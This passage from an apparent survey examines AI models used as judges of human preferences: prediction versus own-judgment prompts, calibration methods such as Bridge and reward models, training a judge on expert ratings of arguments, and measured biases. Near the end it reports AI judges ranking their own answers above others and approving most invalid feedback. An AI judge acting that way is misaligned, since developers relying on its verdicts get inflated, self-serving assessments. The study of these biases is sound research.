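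Two of the ten researchers also supplied most of the 92 labels. R1 supplied 38 (41%) and another researcher supplied 27, while four supplied none. A model whose taste resembled R1's would score well on the own-judgment question without being a better judge of research in general. R1 was not especially representative. When R1 was strongly confident, after discussion, about proposals for the same question, researchers from the other pair agreed 62% of the time over 30 comparisons.

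The average over all the models is more informative than any single row. The average difference is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 points either way if the models are treated as independent. They are not fully independent, since they judged the same pairs and many share a developer, so the true interval is wider. Still, neither prompt is likely to have given models in general a large advantage on these pairs.

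This is weaker evidence about the two questions, because the models' accuracy was close to chance. A model that can't tell which proposal a researcher would prefer will match about half the labels whatever the prompt asks, even if many of its verdicts change. The answers to the two questions should differ most clearly when the model knows something about how people's verdicts differ from its own, as in the pasta example. This prediction prompt gave the model no such knowledge about R1.

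### Whose taste did the models predict?

A separate test gives some idea of how the models arrived at their predictions. Baig and colleagues asked five of them (Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3) to compare the proposals in each pair on one quality at a time: importance, tractability (how likely a competent team of two is to finish the project) and novelty. They then correlated each model's answers with its own predictions and with the researchers' actual choices. A correlation of 1 means the two always moved together, and 0 means they were unrelated.

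| Model's own view of | Correlation with its prediction | Correlation with the researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly predicted that a researcher would choose whatever the models themselves judged important, but those judgments were a poor guide to the actual choices. Their judgments of novelty were a much better guide, yet had almost no relation to their predictions. The models could therefore produce information that would have improved their predictions, but they didn't use it.

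The model seems to have answered the prediction question with its own judgment. Another possibility is that, because raters are supposed to consider what matters in a research area under the rubric, the model predicted that researchers would choose by importance but misjudged what they find important. In either case, telling the model to set aside its own taste did not make it predict other people's accurately.

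A model that had learned R1's taste should match R1 even when R1's colleagues disagree. On the 16 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons went against R1's label, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each matched the label nine times (56%). Guessing would do about as well, though 16 pairs are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict R1's choices.

### More reasoning and more examples

Baig and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. When asked to predict the human verdict, Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also rose from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both formats. When asked for their own judgment, models generally gained less from extra reasoning.

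Reasoning raised Fable 5's score by 12 points when it predicted the human verdict, but that gain amounts to 11 pairs, and the final score was no better than the 60% it reached with its own judgment. Perhaps imagining someone else's verdict takes more work than giving one's own. If so, a developer who wants predictions should be more willing to pay for long reasoning, though a larger gain is little use if it only makes up for a worse start.

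The prediction question might work better if the model had some evidence about the person. Baig and colleagues tested this by adding examples to the prompt. For 30 of the 45 questions, they showed the model the proposals and the researchers' scores, rankings and comments from before and after discussion. The model then predicted verdicts on proposals for the other 15. They ran this with and without the rubric, and repeated it with different splits of the questions to cover all 92 pairs.

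| Added to the prediction prompt | Average agreement, 19 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Rubric | 52% |
| Examples | 54% |
| Examples and rubric | 55% |

These averages are again calculated from the published percentages for each model, and the results varied a good deal between models. With the rubric already in the prompt, adding examples raised GPT-5.6-terra from 48% to 60% and lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Twelve models improved, six got worse and one stayed the same. Kimi K3 reached 66%, the highest score in any of these conditions but well below the estimated human ceiling of 77%.

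Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the standard version of the benchmark because the way models reasoned from them seemed unlikely to generalize. In their written reasoning, models often relied on crude heuristics, such as which techniques a given researcher tended to like. One model described researcher R1 as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3", noted that R1 marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data, and then compared the new proposals with the sorts of project that R1 had rewarded before.

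Their objection makes sense if the aim is to measure good research judgment, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to predict R1. Someone guessing a colleague's verdict would recall what that colleague had liked before, and a dislike of synthetic data is the kind of personal fact that the original prompt lacked. Baig and colleagues asked the models for a prediction but hoped that the answers would reflect general research taste. Anything that helps forecast a person's verdict can improve a prediction, including habits that have little to do with research quality.

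Adding examples of past verdicts improved on the rubric alone by only about 3 points on average, and the models still did not predict well. This is disappointing because thin personal profiles seemed to be the main obstacle in Dong and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, whereas here the models had detailed comments from the people they were predicting. It may be hard to learn a person's taste from a few dozen sets of ratings in a prompt, or the researchers may have been too inconsistent for anyone to learn much from their ratings.

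### Instructions written for people

Adding the rubric to the prediction prompt raised the average by 4 to 5 points and helped 15 of the 19 models, whereas asking for the model's own judgment instead of a prediction changed the average by 0.1 points. The models all judged the same 92 pairs, so the 15 improvements are not independent evidence. Even so, the results suggest that telling a judge what the human raters were looking for may help more than telling it to imagine being one of them.

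The simplest way to convey that is to give the model the raters' own instructions. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave four models, alone and in combination, the human evaluators' instructions word for word and compared the resulting scores with human ones. They used eight evaluation measures on outputs from two data-to-text tasks, in which a system turns structured data into prose.

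The best models and combinations were excellent predictors of the average human score, particularly on content and less so on form, such as fluency. They also correlated far more strongly with the human evaluations than individual human judges did. Instructions of this kind amount to asking the model for its own judgment, so asking for that judgment produced good predictions here.

An average is easier to predict than a person, which makes this result less surprising. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared view of quality with individual quirks, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. One person's ratings would then correlate at about 0.61 with the average of three others. A judge whose ratings matched the shared view exactly would correlate with that average at 0.87. It would predict the group better than any human rater, even with no information about the individuals in it.

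A developer who wants to predict a panel's average score may therefore only need to give the model the panel's instructions and ask for its own judgment. The research proposals were different because each label was one researcher's choice, so even a model that understood the researchers' shared view very well would have missed some labels. That shared view was also weak, since researchers who rated alone agreed only 53% of the time.

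Written instructions probably help a judge more when they contain more that it couldn't have guessed. That may be why the detailed rubric in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment added so little, since most readers already roughly know what a criterion such as coherence means. The rubric for research proposals contains less obvious rules, such as forgiving a plan that is somewhat too long for the fellowship, or ignoring an outdated model or dataset because the team could easily change it. A judge asked only to pick the stronger project would be unlikely to infer these rules.

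Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't always change the verdict. The rubric told raters to focus on a proposal's content, not on how fully it answered the question, and both prompts included this rule. But Baig and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the predictions and found that models often decided between two proposals for the same question by how well each one answered it.

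## Teaching a judge what a human would decide

Asking a judge to predict someone's verdict helps little if the judge has no information about that person. The easiest fix is to put some of the person's past decisions in the prompt. A developer with a few dozen human labels can also use them to correct the judge's ratings, and one with more data and access to the model can train it on human verdicts.

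### Examples of one person's decisions

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, studied 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of replies from an AI assistant. Annotators picked the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, or chose "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments.

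He and colleagues also recorded how the annotators reached their verdicts. Software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. This took about five minutes per pair, compared with less than one minute for the verdict.

For each annotator, the examples came from 40 pairs and the test used the other 60. The judge saw one, two, four or eight examples. It had to match the person's pattern without making "independent assessments", so it was clearly being asked to predict. It first predicted whether the annotator preferred either reply and then, if so, which one. The table shows agreement (which the paper again calls accuracy), averaged over four models from 2024 and 2025 and over the different numbers of examples.

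| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (plain judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons helped most, and the interface log made predictions worse. A long pause over a reply might mean interest, confusion or an interruption, so it's not surprising that the models got little from the raw log.

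The largest gain came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with spoken reasons. Its agreement rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. But He and colleagues tried 64 combinations of model, example type and number of examples, and the average gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, three combinations were significantly better than the plain judge on harmlessness and none were on helpfulness.

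The gains also varied by annotator. Averaged over all the example settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got better at predicting 9 of the 21 harmlessness annotators and worse at predicting the other 12. For one annotator, its agreement rose from 18% to 63%.

Ties probably explain much of this. On harmlessness, the annotators chose "neutral" 43.9% of the time, while the four plain judges chose it between 0.9% and 2.3% of the time. With examples, the models chose it 10% to 20% of the time, which would improve predictions for annotators who often saw no difference and worsen them for those who rarely did. The models had no good way to tell these people apart, because He and colleagues balanced the examples between neutral verdicts and preferences wherever they could, which hid how often each person chose "neutral".

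### One person or the crowd

Three annotators judged each pair, so He and colleagues could compare each person with the majority. Where a majority existed, it matched the individual's verdict 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. These figures overstate how well the majority predicts an individual, because the individual's own vote counts toward the majority, which guarantees a match at least two-thirds of the time. Still, a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would match individual verdicts far more often than any judge in the experiment did, without knowing anything about the individual.

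A judge that always predicted the majority verdict would also be wrong every time a person departed from it, and those are the cases where predicting the individual can add something. On those verdicts, the judges with examples matched the person 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges had learned something about the individual, since predicting the majority would never be right in these cases. But the evidence is weak, because choosing among the three labels at random would be right a third of the time.

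Swapping the examples is a better test, and it shows that the judges learned a little about the person whose verdicts they were predicting. When He and colleagues gave the judges another annotator's examples instead, agreement with that person was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 lower on helpfulness. With a single example, the swap made no difference on harmlessness, but with eight, agreement was about four points higher on both tasks when the examples were the person's own.

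The much simpler method of always guessing the person's most frequent label did about as well as the judges with examples. It reached 50.2% agreement on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the judges. Neither difference was statistically significant.

He et al. did not ask annotators to judge the same pair twice, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with their own earlier judgments. This makes it hard to say how much the predictions could improve. Annotators who often disagreed with the majority were harder to predict on both tasks. They may have had unusual standards that a few examples couldn't convey, or they may have been inconsistent.

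Pooled labels are enough to predict what most reviewers will choose, but predicting one reviewer requires that reviewer's own labels.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

The judge can give its own rating, and a fitted formula can convert that into the rating a human would probably give, so a habit such as often choosing "neutral" or marking harshly doesn't need to go into the prompt. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, Bridge, in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*.

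Bridge assumes that a human rating reflects an underlying score, *H*, for how good people find a response (or, for a pair, how much they prefer one response to the other). The judge has a similar score, *J*, which differs from *H* in a regular way:

> *J* = β*H* + γ*X*

Here *X* stands for features of the response, such as its length, and γ for how much each feature raises or lowers the judge's score relative to people's. The number β sets how strongly the judge's score moves when the human score does. Rearranging gives the human score, *H* = (*J* − γ*X*) / β. A set of cutoffs then turns *H* into probabilities for each possible rating:

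> P(human rating is *k* or lower) = sigmoid(*c*ₖ − *H*)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The cutoffs, *c*ₖ, mark where people switch from one rating to the next. If people often call a tie, the cutoffs on either side of "tie" are far apart.

Fitting the formula takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge assigns to each rating, either directly from the model's output probabilities or by sampling its answer many times (Maia Polo and colleagues sampled 50).
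2. Convert these probabilities into *J*. For a choice between two options, *J* is the logarithm of the odds.
3. Choose the values of β, γ and the cutoffs that make the collected human labels most likely.

Suppose a judge gives a 90% probability that answer B is better (odds of 9 to 1), and the fit gives β = 2, a cutoff of 0 and no effect from other features. A β of 2 halves the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the predicted chance that a human picks B is 75%. B is still the favoured answer, but the developer has a more realistic estimate of how many people will agree.

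Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and several small open models, on two sets of human labels. BigGen Bench has ratings on a five-point rubric, and Chatbot Arena has users' votes between two models' answers. They fitted the formula using 20 to 320 human labels. On both datasets, the corrected ratings matched human verdicts more often than the raw ones, and their probabilities were more realistic. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw ratings, but Bridge was clearly better than the regression on BigGen Bench. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 labelled examples in the prompt helped only marginally, much as it did for the research proposals.

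Most of the improvement came without using any features of the responses. Without them, the correction can make a harsh judge's scores realistic, but it can't change which of two responses the judge rates higher (as long as β is positive), so any ranking mistakes remain.

Correcting for features of the answers, such as length, can change how they rank. In the Chatbot Arena data, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than users did, so the correction adds credit for length. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that when the aim is to match human preferences, corrections should be made relative to those preferences, since removing a preference that people share with the judge would widen the gap. For the pasta question, the added credit for length could push the prediction further toward the long answer with the false claim about salt.

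In the Chatbot Arena tests, Maia Polo and colleagues gave the GPT models a version of AlpacaEval's mixed prompt but asked the open models for their own judgment. The correction turns both kinds of rating into predictions of the human verdict, so the prompt's wording matters only if it changes how much information the ratings contain.

The formula's simplicity is also a weakness. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies a related problem, how evaluators combine ratings of separate criteria into an overall score. It proves that the best linear formula can be about as bad as random guessing, even for evaluators who never lower the overall score when a criterion improves. On hotel reviews, a more flexible method predicted overall scores better than a linear one, but the improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A linear correction may therefore predict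 verdicts well enough even when its coefficients are a poor guide to what people value.

### What a reward model predicts

With more labels, a developer can train the judge itself. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the usual rule, which goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

> P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

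Training raises the probability of the choices that people made. Suppose 100 reviewers compare the two pasta answers and 75 choose B. The scores that fit these labels best give B a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that a reviewer prefers B, so B's score is higher than A's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

A reward model predicts human verdicts however its prompt is worded, because the best-fitting scores depend on the labels. The wording may affect where training starts and how the model scores unfamiliar answers, but not what training rewards. If the reviewers preferred flattering answers, the reward model would learn to score them higher.

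Because each answer gets only one score, the rule also treats the labellers as a single group. If half of them strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, A and B get equal scores, just as they would if no one had a preference. He and colleagues similarly criticize standard training on pooled preferences for learning one preference function for everyone.

### Learning from a model's verdicts

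The labels can also come from a language model. In Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, a model read two responses and a written principle and chose the response that fitted the principle better. These choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. A reward model trained on the model's labels predicts that model's verdicts. People influence those verdicts through the principles they wrote and through whatever the labelling model had already learned about human preferences.

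In Meta's self-rewarding language models of 2024, the same model wrote answers and judged them. It wrote several answers to a question, scored them, and then trained on pairs made from its best-scored and worst-scored answers. Repeating this can improve both the answers and the judging, but nothing in the loop corrects an error that the model consistently makes, so if it scores the claim about salt as correct, training will reinforce that claim.

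J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, trains a judge on pairs of answers constructed so that the better one is already known. For a mathematics problem, one solution reaches the right result and the other doesn't. For an ordinary chat request, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request. The judge reasons before it decides, and training rewards it for picking the intended winner. No person has to compare the answers, so the judge can't learn human mistakes from these labels. It may instead learn to spot the particular weaknesses the developers built in.

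None of these methods suits philosophical arguments well, because a correct result is rarely available and the model's own verdict may need improving.

### The conceptual reasoning judge

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents expert ratings for arguments of this sort. The dataset, now called LMCA, pairs short texts that defend a position in areas such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety with critiques of those texts. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on six narrower qualities, such as clarity and how central the disputed claim is.

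One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "focused, devastating".

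The standard LMCA prompt uses an own-judgment question, "How good is the critique, all things considered?", followed by guidance on what the scores mean. It doesn't mention the experts, but the model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes how researchers trained the model Qwen 3.6-27B on these ratings. They kept the prompt but told the model to reply with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This setup makes the rating repeatable, and the experts don't have to write out reasoning for the judge to learn from. Without reasoning, the untrained model's error was only slightly higher, at 0.108 instead of 0.100.

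The error is calculated for pairs of critiques of the same text. It is zero if the judge ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert. If the judge reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives only 0.02. In Cooper and colleagues' original tests, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

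The researchers did not train the judge to hit the expert's rating on average alone. A judge could then answer a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which averages 4.5 but makes no sense as an opinion. They spread the target over nearby digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If *y* is that rating on the judge's scale and *s* is the width of the curve, the target probability of digit *k* is proportional to:

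> exp(−(*k* − *y*)² / 2*s*²)

Training moves the judge's probabilities toward this curve. Missing by one digit therefore costs little, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, for three passes over the training data. All five judges beat the untrained model on critiques they had not seen. The judges closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before answering and had its ratings averaged over three attempts.

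Three passes were too few. On one of the five splits, the error was 0.1106 before training, 0.0758 after three passes and 0.0532 after twelve. The twelve-pass judge more than halved the original error even though it learned from fewer critiques than the three-pass judge (262 versus 343). This is only one split, but it suggests that the main results understate what the method can do.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge rated none that high. For 42 equally weak critiques written by people, training cut the share rated 0.9 or higher from 10% to none.

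The untrained model may have overrated fluent, confident writing. The dataset may also exaggerate the problem, since Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because AI judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly.

### Better judgment or imitation?

A judge can reduce its error on LMCA without getting better at assessing arguments. It might instead learn superficial signs of a weak critique, or the expert's personal views. The researchers' additional tests mostly concern the superficial signs.

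The trained judges kept their advantage over the untrained model when the critiques were reworded. They rated the reworded critiques very close to the originals, so they can't simply have memorized the wording of bad critiques. But the untrained model's ratings barely changed either, even though it was easily fooled, so stable ratings don't show that a judge is good.

Translation into Mandarin is a harder test, because hardly any of the original wording survives. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. The longer training run did much better. It reduced the error on Mandarin critiques from 0.0980 to 0.0547, almost the same as in English, so what that judge learned wasn't tied to English phrasing.

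Some superficial signs survive both tests. A faithful translation of a long, detailed critique, for example, is still long and detailed. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the long critiques they had written themselves were almost always strong and that model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well "in meaningless ways". A more convincing test would compare only critiques of similar length by the same kind of author, human or model, so that these signs would be of little help to the judge.

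The expert's personal views are harder to rule out. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the judge learned largely from Cooper's ratings and scores well on the test by matching them. One text in LMCA claims that poverty doesn't limit freedom, because only active interference by other people can. A critique describes two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed, and argues that they are equally unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35, while three other experts rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. Training on Cooper's rating would teach the judge to give about 0.35, whether or not that is the better assessment.

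This example is not typical. Cooper and colleagues found that three other experts differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, on a measure that combines all the rated qualities. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.20 to 0.21. After seven to eight hours of discussion about 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained. These ratings are a much firmer basis for training than those of the research proposals, where experts rating alone agreed little more often than chance. A judge that learns to predict Cooper's ratings will probably move closer to the other experts too. Researchers could check this by scoring the judge against the other experts on critiques where they disagree with Cooper.

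A judge can also imitate human ratings too closely. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, so a model that reproduced the experts' average perfectly would score 100. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. If that estimate is right, a judge that scored 95 would predict these experts' ratings better than the ideal judge would, but it would be worse at judging arguments.

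## Whether predicting the human removes the judge's biases

Some AI judges favour long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Asking such a judge to predict a human reviewer's verdict might reduce this bias by directing the model to what the reviewer cares about, since the reviewer may find long answers tedious. But the model might instead predict that the reviewer favours long answers as much as it does. The bias would then remain, and it would be harder to notice because the model would present it as the reviewer's preference.

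People similarly overestimate how many others share their opinions, a mistake psychologists call the false consensus effect. *People will agree what I think* (2024) investigates this effect in language models. The research proposals gave some reason to suspect it in AI judges, since the models' own views of importance were closely related to their predictions but only weakly to the researchers' choices. But a reviewer ought to consider importance, and a test for bias needs a feature that should make no difference to the verdict.

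### A test for excess bias

A developer can separate the two possibilities by changing one irrelevant feature and measuring three shifts. For length, the test works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers, A and B. Record how often the judge picks B as its own choice, how often it predicts that reviewers will pick B, and how often reviewers really do.
2. Pad every answer B with words that add no information, and repeat all three measurements with new reviewers.
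3. For each measurement, subtract the first share from the second. The result is the shift that the padding caused.

The excess bias is the part of the prediction's shift that the reviewers don't share:

> excess bias = shift in predictions − shift in human verdicts

Suppose padding makes the judge pick B 12 percentage points more often when it gives its own verdict and 15 points more often when it predicts the reviewers' verdict, while the reviewers pick B 5 points more often. Five of the prediction's 15 points correctly reflect the reviewers' own bias toward length, and the other 10 are excess bias.

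In this invented example, asking the judge to predict the reviewers' verdicts made its length bias worse. Padding shifted the judge's own verdicts only 7 points more than it shifted the reviewers', so those verdicts would have predicted the effect on people better than its actual predictions did. Perhaps the model added a stereotype that people are easily impressed by length to its own preference for longer answers. The table compares this result with three other invented patterns.

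| Pattern | Own judgment | Prediction | Human verdicts | Excess bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | +12 | +15 | +5 | 10 |
| The model predicts the reviewers' bias correctly | +12 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| The model projects its own bias | +12 | +12 | +5 | 7 |
| The model expects unbiased reviewers | 0 | 0 | +5 | −5 |

The test is informative only if the model and the reviewers respond differently to the feature. If padding moved both by 5 points, a model that substituted its own preference for theirs would look like a perfect predictor. Refusal is a promising feature to test because *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three language models preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than human annotators did.

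It also takes a lot of data. If padding changes a quarter of the verdicts on 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points for each shift and about 7 for the excess bias, so an excess of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the excess falls to about 3.5 points.

Changing a single feature matters because ordinary answers differ in many ways. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge preferred stories by reasoning models 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2%. Surface style seems to explain part of the gap, but the stories also differed in plot and character.

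No study described below measured all three shifts. Each measured the judge's biases under only one of the two questions, usually the one asking for its own judgment, so none can show directly whether asking the other question would have reduced them.

### Length, lists and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full test. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, for example by making an answer longer without changing anything else. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, which produced the comparison answer. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in a pair, traces of rewriting could not easily explain a preference for one of them. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote was the human verdict.

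Four reward models scored the same pairs. A reward model learns to predict human choices, so the difference between its preference and people's is a form of excess bias.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 26.6 |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | about the same | about 0 |

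The judge's preference for structure is the strongest in the table, but nearly all of it matches human preference. A developer without the human figures might have tried to remove it first.

Training a model to predict people therefore does not guarantee that it will have only their biases. Part of the gap may arise because the reward models learned from other people's choices. Another, more general explanation is that longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, so length helps predict what people will choose. A model that has learned to rely on length may still reward padding that people can see is empty.

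This could also help explain why studies disagree about length. Research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that AI judges prefer longer answers more than people do. But the six judges in the Bridge experiments valued length less than Chatbot Arena's users did. Those users were comparing ordinary answers, whose extra length may have been useful.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges, asking for their own verdict on "which response is better". The three judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, but they were not asked to predict what people would prefer. They might have correctly predicted that people dislike padding and still have favored it in their own verdicts.

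### Order and the motivating question

For the research-proposal benchmark, Baig and colleagues asked the same models both to predict the human verdict and to give their own, but they report the biases below only for the prediction question.

One of these is order bias. The researchers scored the proposals before the models made their predictions, so the order in a model's prompt could not affect the human verdict. The human shift is therefore zero, and any consistent preference for the proposal listed first or second is excess bias.

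Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' predicted probabilities by 4 to 25 points on average, but asking again with the order unchanged also moved them by 3 to 19 points. Qwen3.7-Max changed the most after a swap, by 25 points, but it also changed by 16 points without one. Fable 5 changed by about 4 points with or without a swap. Much of the apparent order bias is therefore randomness, though for several models the order clearly added to it. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so they don't show whether a model favoured the first or second proposal.

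The other bias is that the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them, which the rubric forbade. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the models' explanations. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the explanations rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

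Hiding the question raised the agreement of five models by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That gain amounts to about three pairs per model, so its size is very uncertain. Average agreement across all 19 models rose from 33% to 47%, from worse than a coin toss to about as good as one.

The researchers also saw the motivating question, and it may have influenced them despite the rule. But hiding it from the models brought their predictions closer to the researchers' verdicts, so the models had probably given it more weight than the researchers did. Neither the rule nor the instruction to predict someone else's taste prevented this. The bias might have been even larger if the models had been asked for their own judgment.

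Hiding the question also lowered the agreement of the best model, Fable 5, from 69% to 61% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, although the average for the five models did not change. The question seems to contain useful information about what a proposal is for, so hiding it removes that information along with the distraction.

### Questions worded as their opposites

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether the developer asks about a quality or its absence. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges pairs of questions such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". A judge that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. The judges had to recognize true answers, toxic text, grammatical sentences and responses that help with a prohibited goal.

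Every judge contradicted itself on some items, from 5.7% of them for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Exactly one of two contradictory answers is wrong, so even GPT-5-mini answered wrongly at least 2.8% of the time because of the wording alone.

The Llama models answered yes more often than the average judge, and OpenAI's models less often, by 2.4 points or less in both families. Llama 3.2 1B was 0.2 points above the average, so an unusually strong tendency to answer yes can't explain why it contradicted itself so much.

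In all of these, the model was asked for its own judgment. The same experiment would be easy to run on predictions, by asking the model whether a reviewer called a response toxic and then whether the reviewer called it non-toxic. As with order, rewording the model's question can't change a verdict the reviewer has already given, so any consistent shift in the predictions would be excess bias.

Scores can depend on equally trivial details. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked judges for their own scores of single answers, using a rubric from 1 to 5. Listing the rubric's levels from 5 down to 1, instead of from 1 up to 5, changed GPT-4o's score for 20% to 24% of answers, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's score for 32% to 46%. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. All the judges ran on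 the least random setting, so chance should account for little of this.

### Accepting wrong outputs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a more serious bias, the tendency to approve bad work. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had language models write feedback on the mistakes. Human experts labelled each comment from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the comments under a prompt that asked whether each one accurately addressed a mistake, which calls for the model's own verdict rather than a prediction of the experts' verdict.

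The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most critical, catching 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

Agreement with the experts hides this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts 90.7% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% for a judge that accepts every comment.

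The prediction question probably would not help here. To predict that an expert will reject a comment, the judge usually has to find the mistake in it, and these judges seem to have missed most of the mistakes. Experts also accept more than nine comments in ten, so a judge with that information has good reason to predict "valid" whenever it is unsure. The question might help if the judges had noticed the mistakes and passed the comments out of leniency. The prompt described the comments as a teaching assistant's work, which could have encouraged leniency, but Jain and colleagues did not test other descriptions.

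### Self-preference

AI judges often rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. They prompted each model to act as "an expert US physician" and rank the answers by overall clinical judgment, which assigns the model a role but still calls for its own judgment.

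A model may rank its own answers highly because they are better. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, so its self-preference was 0.97 places, below the average.

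Rankings revealed biases that scores alone would not have shown. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the comparison is only with other AI judges. A model that leans toward more testing will write answers that recommend more tests and then rank those answers highly. Whether this is bias or good medicine depends on what is best for patients, and the other judges may be wrong about that. Similarly, doubling an answer's length in the study was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but without physicians' rankings we can't tell how much of this preference they would share.

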